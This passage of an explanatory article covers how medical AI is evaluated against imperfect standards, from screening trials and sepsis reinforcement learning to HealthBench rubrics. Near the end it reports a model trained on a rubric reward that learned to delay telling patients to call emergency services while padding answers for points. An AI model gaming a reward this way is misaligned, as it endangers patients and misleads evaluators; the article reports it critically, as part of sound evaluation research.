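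*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared an older and a newer version of a commercial program on both groups. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. The update had made the program better at recognizing cancers that radiologists also found, but not the ones they had missed. An evaluation that used only screen-detected cancers would have shown clear progress and missed the lack of improvement on interval cancers, even though a biopsy had confirmed every label.

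Another way around the gatekeeper effect is to let the program influence who gets examined. In a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to the joint conference that decides on further tests, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Cancers that only the program flagged could then be confirmed, although the doctors at the conference could still decide against further tests.

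### A randomized trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

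Random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups without establishing who was right about each image. The groups should contain about the same number of cancers, so if AI-supported reading misses fewer, fewer should surface between screenings. These interval cancers are usually found through symptoms, regardless of how the radiologists or the program assessed the mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher, and the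 upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. But sensitivity was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more cancers or if there are fewer interval cancers. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper (2026) gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes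 from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. A biopsy confirms that a cancer is present but can't show what it would have done if left alone, so a program scored against biopsy results gets as much credit for finding a harmless cancer as a dangerous one. In MASAI, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 might have been found at a later screening or might never have appeared.

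The position paper takes the more favorable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and include many of the cases that raise concerns about overdiagnosis. These results are encouraging, but a small invasive cancer can be harmless too. Later screening rounds would be a better test, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds and the two groups' totals should move closer together.

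The trial tested radiologists working with a program, so it can't show how good the program would be alone. It also took nearly five years, from the start of enrollment in April 2021 to the end of the last two-year follow-up in December 2025, and developers may have replaced the software by then. A panel of experts could have scored a new version within weeks, but their scores wouldn't have shown how many cancers it would miss.

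### Knee X-rays and the patient's own report

For some conditions, the patient has information that isn't in the doctor's reading. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the US report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The additional pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage inside it that the scale misses.

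To find out, a group of American researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it, and the researchers kept 1,295 of them for testing. Pain was on a 100-point scale. They then fitted an equation of the form

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

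where b is the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees have the same severity score. If a severity measure accounts for part of the difference, b shrinks when that measure enters the equation. The researchers did the same for income and education.

| Severity measure | Racial gap in pain, points | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap explained | Share of education gap explained |
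|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – | – | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

Much of what the network had learned would have counted as error if it had been scored against the radiologist's grade. The grade and other standard X-ray features explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions. The rest could reflect damage that the grading scale ignores, but it could also reflect something else that shows up on an X-ray and correlates with pain, such as body weight or the patient's race.

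The researchers checked several of these possibilities. The network still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income or education, and they found no sign that it relied on body weight or on which clinic took the image. Its advantage remained when they sorted its predictions into five grades, so it did not come from using a finer scale. The racial makeup of the training data did matter. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did, while networks trained on equally large but mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

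Pain is in some ways a different target from the grade, rather than a better measure of the same thing. The grade describes damage to the joint, and people with badly damaged knees sometimes feel little pain. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Even a perfect reader of X-rays would probably fall far short of 100%, because pain also depends on things that no X-ray shows. A low score against reported pain is therefore poor evidence that a system has misread the knee. The comparison also favored the network, which was trained to predict pain, while the radiologists were grading joint damage.

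Some evidence suggests that the network found real damage. Among patients with the same initial grade, those with more severe predictions tended to have worse grades later. The effect was small, but it supports the network's predictions by the radiologists' own standard. Among patients with the same initial pain, more severe predictions also went with higher odds of severe pain later.

The choice of target could affect who gets treated. If doctors considered surgery for knees with severe pain and severe damage, judging damage by the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much the additional patients would benefit from a new knee. Neither the grade nor the pain score measures that benefit. Pain after surgery would, but it can be recorded only for patients whose surgeons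 chose to operate.

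## Treatment and testing decisions: judging actions the doctors did not take

A biopsy can show who was right about a tumor, but a patient's outcome often can't show who was right about a treatment. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a liter of fluid, a program would have given none, and the patient dies. The fluid might have done the harm, or the patient might have died without it too. To credit the program for being right to disagree, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened if the doctor had followed its recommendation.

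### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced a program that recommends both doses. They built it with reinforcement learning, which looks for the actions that lead to the highest reward in the long run:

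1. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted the patients' conditions at each step into 750 groups, called states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible combinations.
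4. A record earned a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
5. Using 80% of the admissions, they counted how often each combination of doses in each state led to each possible next state. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times.
6. The program calculated the expected reward for every combination in every state, switched to the best one, and repeated this until no switch helped.

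The researchers built 500 versions and used the remaining 20% of admissions to choose one. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. It would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors.

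These values imply a very large benefit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion between a policy's value V and its death rate m:

V ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m)

Here T is the number of steps and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, set at 0.99 for the AI Clinician. With about 14 steps, the doctors' value corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's value corresponds to a death rate of less than 2%. That would mean adjusting two supportive treatments could have prevented roughly nine deaths in ten, which is hard to believe.

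### Why matching doses went with survival

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, and that it rose the further the actual dose was above or below the recommended one.

This pattern can appear even if the dose makes no difference. Suppose 800 patients are mildly ill, with a 5% risk of death, and 200 are severely ill, with a 40% risk. Doctors give a low dose to 90% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. A useless program recommends the low dose for everyone.

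| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's dose matched the program's | 720 | 40 | 52 | 6.8% |
| Doctor's dose was higher | 80 | 160 | 68 | 28.3% |

Patients who received the program's dose died about a quarter as often as the others, but only because fewer of them were severely ill. This is *confounding*, since the severity of the illness affects both the treatment and the outcome. An evaluator can compare patients of similar recorded severity, but their doctors may have noticed something that nobody recorded.

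Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, found the same problem in real data when they studied a similar program on the same Boston database. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. A policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

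The dose levels explain part of this. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so all but the highest recommended level are close to zero on the scale of the graph. As a result, the curve mostly shows that patients who receive large doses die more often. Averaging also distorts the curve. In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues acknowledged that a patient who got a liter too much and later a liter too little would count as a perfect match.

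### Reweighting the doctors' records

The estimated values of 56.9 and 84.5 came from a better method, *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of it called *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records of decisions similar to those the new policy would have made.

The method is simple when there is only one decision. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 16 of the 20 survived. The method evaluates a policy that would have treated all 100 by counting each treated patient as five (a weight of 1/0.20 = 5) and giving the other 80 a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate is 16 × 5 / 100 = 80%.

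A stay in intensive care involves many decisions. The probability of a particular record, with states s and actions a, under a policy π is

P(record) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The p terms describe how patients respond to treatment, and they are the same whoever chooses it. If we divide the record's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, these terms cancel. Only the choices remain:

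w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doctors(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_doctors(a₂|s₂)] × …

The new policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all N records, where R is the reward. A few huge weights can make this average very unstable, so researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, as the AI Clinician's developers did. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

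Importance sampling can give a high value to a policy that departs from normal practice. If 80% of doctors withhold a drug and the patients of the other 20% do better, a policy that always gives the drug scores well, even though it agrees with only one doctor in five. But the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The evaluator also needs a good estimate of how often doctors chose each action, and doctors must sometimes have chosen the action the policy recommends.

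A learned policy can favor an action without good evidence when doctors have almost never tried it. Gottesman and colleagues saw programs recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the option with almost no data looked better. The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by leaving out rare transitions. More than 5% of patients had received the recommended doses in 513 of the 750 states, but in the other 237, the evidence for the recommendation came from 5% of patients or fewer.

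### How disagreement uses up the data

If a policy recommends a single dose at each step, one mismatch with the doctors' choice gives a record zero weight, because the policy could not have produced that record. If the policy matches the doctors' choice with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the share of records that match at all T steps is pᵀ. The table shows how many of 17,000 records would remain usable after ten decisions, and after the 18 four-hour steps in 72 hours.

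| Match rate per decision | Usable after 10 decisions | Usable after 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,928 | 2,552 |
| 70% | 480 | 28 |
| 50% | 17 | fewer than 1 |

In practice, matches at successive steps aren't independent. A stable patient may need no drugs for days, and a program can easily match the doctor at every step. More records may therefore be usable than the formula predicts, but they come from unusual patients. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had usable records under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 records were usable.

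Komorowski and colleagues reduced this loss by treating their policy as if it chose the recommended doses 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations the remaining 1%. Every record then keeps some weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly, each of the other combinations has a probability of about 0.0004, so one mismatch makes a record count about 2,400 times less than a match would, other things being equal.

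The more a policy departs from existing practice, the less evidence there is to judge it by. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude that reinforcement learning will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. Importance sampling doesn't penalize a policy for departing from practice, as the agreement rate does, but its estimates are uncertain where a program might add the most.

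*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) describes filling some gaps in the records with predicted outcomes for actions that nobody took. If a patient received 20 units of potassium, for instance, the added entry predicts the result of giving 40. This makes more records usable, but the policy's score then depends on who made the predictions. If doctors made them, a policy that chooses better than the doctors do can lose credit again.

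### Criticism and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original article, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to difficult cases in which the program disagreed with the doctors. The doctors' score included patients who died despite good care, but those patients could drop out of the program's score if it recommended a different treatment.

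Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy could be scored only on patients who had received no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a good answer to the claim that the program scored well by recommending inaction, but it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients are left in the comparison. The patients left in the AI Clinician's comparison could have been unusual in some other way, such as having short stays. Komorowski and colleagues concede that "little inference can be drawn" from the records where the program and the doctors differ, whichever was right.

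Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the program and reported a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence, because they used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues also objected that one patient's case, assessed with a different model, is little evidence about theirs. More generally, the critics worried that four-hour steps are too long for drugs that act almost at once. If a patient's pressure falls, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one step, the average pressure for that step may look normal, as if the patient had been given the drug without having low pressure. The developers agreed that four hours was coarse and said the program was a proof of concept, not ready for use on patients.

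Some of the program's departures from practice may also have been arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy with 100 states, then retrained it four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original in 26% of cases. Several doses may be about equally good, in which case a policy deserves no credit for choosing one over another. Otherwise, most of these policies must often be wrong.

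Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis data, varying the policies, patient groups, rewards and scoring methods. The policies' rankings changed with the scoring method and the reward, and policies that chose doses at random sometimes beat the trained ones. A random policy departs from the doctors' decisions arbitrarily, so any measure that ranks it above a trained policy needs checking before anyone relies on it.

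### What randomized trials have found

No published randomized trial appears to have tested whether the AI Clinician's advice saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. Missing data is also a practical obstacle. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarizes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

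Experiments with doctors have mostly not measured whether treatments the doctors did not choose would have been better for patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions change what doctors prescribe. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts rated every combination of doses for a case and the highest-rated combination counted as optimal, so expert opinion was again the reference standard.

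Trials have, however, tested the general direction in which the AI Clinician departed from practice. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, report on ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in 1,000 patients whose blood pressure was still low after a liter of fluid. Half were assigned to less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and half to more fluid and later vasopressors. Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, gives the results:

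| | Earlier vasopressors | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressors within 24 hours | 87% | 68% |
| Fluid by 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 1% | 5% |

The AI Clinician was meant to choose different doses for different patients, and it also made recommendations for people who were less ill than those in the trial, so the trial doesn't refute it. But if moving the average patient toward its recommendations has no visible effect on survival, nearly all of its very large estimated benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients.

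*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for when to add vasopressin to the usual vasopressor, with data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. The rule started vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors did, and its value, estimated by importance sampling, was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for other recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule would have. A separate observational study, *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, used existing records to imitate a trial. It concluded that patients benefited from early treatment, as quoted in a trial listing, Power's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock*.

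In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes in a randomized trial. The trial was probably VASSPR, which took place mostly in Utah. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* says it compared adding vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute with waiting until it reached 0.4. VASSPR did not test the learned rule, which could still be better than both strategies. But the trial result weakens the case for the rule's main departure from practice, even though that case had rested on data from thousands of patients in several hospital databases.

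### Heart-attack tests that nobody ordered

In sepsis, the hospital at least knows whether each patient survived. When doctors decide not to test, the diagnosis itself can remain unknown, as with the women in breast screening who never had a biopsy. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only when the human decision-maker chose to act or test. For example, if a doctor sends a patient home without a heart test, nobody learns what the test would have found.

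In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied this problem in emergency patients who might have been having a heart attack. Doctors could order a stress test or pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. The researchers trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to a treatment that restores blood flow, such as a stent. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

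Over-testing was the easier error to establish because the test results were known. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. Doctors might have had good reasons to suspect a blockage that weren't recorded in the data, but if such reasons were common, the tests should have found more blockages.

Under-testing was harder to judge. The model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but their doctors might have seen something reassuring that the model did not account for. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these patients. Many had serious heart problems or died in the following weeks, at rates high enough to suggest that doctors should have tested them. This doesn't prove that a test would have helped, since some of those patients might have died even if tested.

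To find out, the researchers used the fact that some emergency shifts order more tests than others. Patients don't choose their shift according to how many tests its doctors order, so similar patients receive different amounts of testing partly by chance. The calculation works like this, with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients arrive on shifts that test 30% of them, and 60 die within a year. Another 1,000 arrive on shifts that test 20%, and 70 die. Then

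deaths prevented per extra test = (70 − 60) / (300 − 200) = 0.10

The comparison uses deaths, which are recorded for every patient, so it doesn't require knowing which untested patients had a blockage.

Across all patients, shifts that tested more did not have clearly better outcomes, but patients with high predicted risk were less likely to die if they arrived on one of those shifts. Patients with low predicted risk gained nothing. Doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, and ordering more or fewer tests overall could not correct both errors. The researchers suggested that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

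This method can credit a model for recommending tests that most doctors didn't order, but only if high-testing and low-testing shifts receive similar patients and don't differ in other ways that affect survival. If the doctors who test more are also better at treating heart attacks, the method will attribute the benefit of their skill to the tests. Reading the result as the effect of a test also requires assuming that patients tested on a low-testing shift would have been tested on a high-testing one too. Even then, the result applies only to patients whose testing depends on the shift, not to those whom no shift would test. It can support the model's advice for a group of patients, but it can't show which individual recommendations were right.

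### Lenient and strict judges

Mullainathan had earlier worked with Jon Kleinberg and others on a similar problem in New York City's courts. Their 2018 study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, examined whether a program could decide better than judges which defendants to release before trial. A judge who releases someone soon learns whether that person returns to court, but no one learns what a jailed defendant would have done.

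Some judges release more people than others, and courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation to compare the program with strict judges. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return to court. The strict one releases 800, of whom 76 fail to return. The program then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 30 of those 100 had failed to return, 60 failures remain among the other 800. The program has matched the strict judge's release rate with 16 fewer failures, and every outcome in the calculation is known.

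This comparison needs similar caseloads, but it doesn't require the program to have all the information the judges had. It can evaluate the program's decision to jail someone whom a lenient judge released, but not its decision to release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. Applied to heart tests, it could show which tests to drop but not which to add.

The study's best-known figures depend on a stronger assumption. In one simulation, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. Because the program would release some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would behave from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed them for good reasons that weren't in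 the data, the estimated gains would be too high. The researchers tested how much their results depended on this and still found gains.

A judge's decisions may also differ from the program's because the judge has a different goal. For example, if a judge cares most about preventing violence, a program's better predictions of missed court dates don't show that the judge made a mistake. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues checked several kinds of crime and the effects on racial disparities. The same issue arises in medicine if a program is designed to maximize survival and a patient would rather avoid aggressive treatment.

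### When only a randomized trial will do

Only a trial can reliably show that a treatment works if doctors almost never use it, because existing records contain too few examples to reweight. A trial is also necessary when doctors base their choices on unrecorded information, unless chance variation, such as differences between shifts, can substitute for one. Long sequences of unusual decisions also require a trial because, even if some doctor has made each decision before, perhaps none has made all of them for the same patient.

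Random assignment, as in the MASAI trial of breast screening, removes the need to know why doctors chose as they did. But a trial compares whole strategies, so, like a win rate in Go, it can show that one is better without showing which decisions made it better.

Trials also need many patients to detect a realistic benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group. ARISE FLUIDS had about 500 in each, so it could have missed an effect of that size.

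Researchers need fewer patients if they randomize only the cases where the doctor and the program disagree, because the other patients would get the same treatment either way. Suppose the two disagree about half of all patients, and following the program in those cases lowers mortality by 4 percentage points. Across all patients the difference would be only 2 points, so a trial that included everyone would need roughly four times as many participants as one limited to the disputed half. Doctors could ethically take part only while they were unsure which treatment was better, so a program's most surprising recommendations may be the hardest to test.

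## Language models in diagnosis: solved cases and rubrics written by physicians

A diagnosis is easier to score than a treatment, because later tests often establish what was wrong with the patient whatever the doctors did. Some evaluators therefore test language models on old cases whose diagnosis is known, so a model gets credit for a correct diagnosis even if every physician in the comparison missed it. Others ask physicians to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for what a good answer should or shouldn't contain, and count how many the model's answer meets. Evaluators can use rubrics to score advice that has no single right answer, but only on the points the physicians thought to include.

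### Microsoft's simulated patients

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and the second picks tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the last checks the panel's work. *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians in October 2026. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had described the test in an earlier version:

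1. The researchers took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The physician or AI system taking the test starts with two or three sentences about the patient.
2. The test-taker asks questions and orders specific tests. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only the findings requested. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the rest of the case.
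3. The test-taker commits to a diagnosis. A third model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be much the same.
4. The cost is $300 for each round of questions, which counts as a visit, plus the price of every test on a US health system's price list.

Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model grader on five. In four of those, they thought the grader had been too strict.

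In the 2025 version, the physicians were not allowed to look anything up, because they might have found the cases online. Critics could fairly call this unrealistic. The *Science* study also tested physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that this raised their score from 22% to 36%, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

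A Chinese account of the study, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the estimated costs for the journal cases:

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-5 alone was 43 points ahead of the physicians. The panel of five added only four more points but cut the cost by a third. Without the cost measure, a system could score well by ordering every available test. The measure leaves out the risks of invasive tests and the cost of treating someone for the wrong disease.

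One patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, used by itself, investigated a possible nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO took into account the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

### How far solved cases represent practice

The journal picks cases that are hard and instructive, which puts doctors at a disadvantage. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right in 90% of cases and err independently. If a journal prints only the cases the doctor got wrong, the doctor scores 0% on them and the program 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. The real selection effect is much weaker, since the physicians who took the test hadn't treated the patients, but the cases were probably chosen partly because they puzzle doctors.

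The lead shrinks on more ordinary cases, from 47 points on the journal cases to 33 on the emergency ones. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of an OpenAI reasoning model in which the lead was smaller still, at about 12 points. From the written record at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of 76 actual emergency patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for a physician. The two studies used different systems, physicians and scoring, so they don't show how much of the drop between them comes from the cases.

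None of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. False alarms matter a great deal when disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious rare disease, a program that recognizes 83% of them finds about eight. If it also diagnoses a rare disease in 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms, and only about one in seven of its rare-disease diagnoses is right, though its score on the journal cases would still be 83%.

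The physicians were also generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. Researchers can't make that comparison with the published cases, because a hospital team had already solved every one. On these cases, a system can outperform the physicians recruited for the study, but not the doctors who established the diagnosis. Patients whose disease nobody identified don't become test cases, much like the emergency patients whose hearts nobody tested.

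The gatekeeper adds a smaller problem because it has access to the published diagnosis when it invents missing test results. If that diagnosis were wrong, the invented results would tend to support it and steer a system that suspected the real disease away from the correct answer.

A score for the final diagnosis is also a poor measure of the reasoning that led to it. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Network Open* that scored models on five parts of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Scoring that list depends more on expert opinion, because a biopsy can confirm a final diagnosis but can't show which other conditions were worth considering.

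### HealthBench

Most medical questions that people ask a chatbot don't end in a confirmed diagnosis. OpenAI built HealthBench, released in May 2025, to score replies to such questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, many of them synthetic, and the model under test writes the next reply. The rubrics came from 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and

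score = points for the criteria met / total of all the positive points

Here is an invented rubric for a patient with chest pain:

- tells the patient to call an ambulance (+10)
- asks about current medication (+5)
- uses plain language (+3)
- recommends a drug that the author considers dangerous here (−8)

A reply that meets the first and third criteria scores 13/18, or 72%, even if it reaches the advice through a diagnosis the author hadn't thought of. An unexpected answer can therefore earn credit. But if the reply also warns of a real drug interaction that isn't in the rubric, the score stays at 72%. If it recommends the drug that the author wrongly thought dangerous, the score falls to 5/18, or 28%. So a system that knows more than the author may gain nothing from that knowledge, or may lose points because of the author's mistake, as with a faulty answer key in a science exam.

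OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Physicians agreed with one another roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes. Like the alternative annotator test, this comparison measures the grader's agreement with the panel, which could itself be wrong. The comparison also leaves out the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

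OpenAI then asked physicians to write their own replies. Physicians who could start from replies by September 2024 models improved on them, on average. Other physicians, who started from replies by April 2025 models, did not raise the scores.

Physicians may have had nothing left to add, or the rubric may have missed what they added. Removing a subtle error or a page of needless warnings would raise the score only if a criterion covered the change. The score could even fall, because a shorter reply may meet fewer of the positive criteria. OpenAI could have checked by showing both versions to physicians who hadn't seen the rubric, or by looking at what happened to patients who followed each.

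OpenAI's o3, the best model when HealthBench came out, scored 60%. Three months later, GPT-5 scored 67%. On a harder set of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5 scored 46%. These gains probably reflect real improvement, since many criteria cover basic things such as sending an emergency patient to hospital. As scores approach the maximum, a larger share of the lost points is likely to come from doubtful criteria, so a higher score will be weaker evidence that a model is better.

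### Training against a rubric

By 2026 researchers were also using rubrics to train medical models, with a model judge awarding the points. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Several of these models improved on benchmarks, and in two reports clinicians also rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. Other results were worse. In one study, the reward was the sum of the rubric items, and the model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

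A team can cause the same problem without any training by trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score. In another study in the review, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points as scored by the judge, but by 13.1 points as scored by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, a loss that only scoring against known diagnoses could reveal.

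Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing every such change on cases that weren't used to develop it, with assessors who don't know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it.

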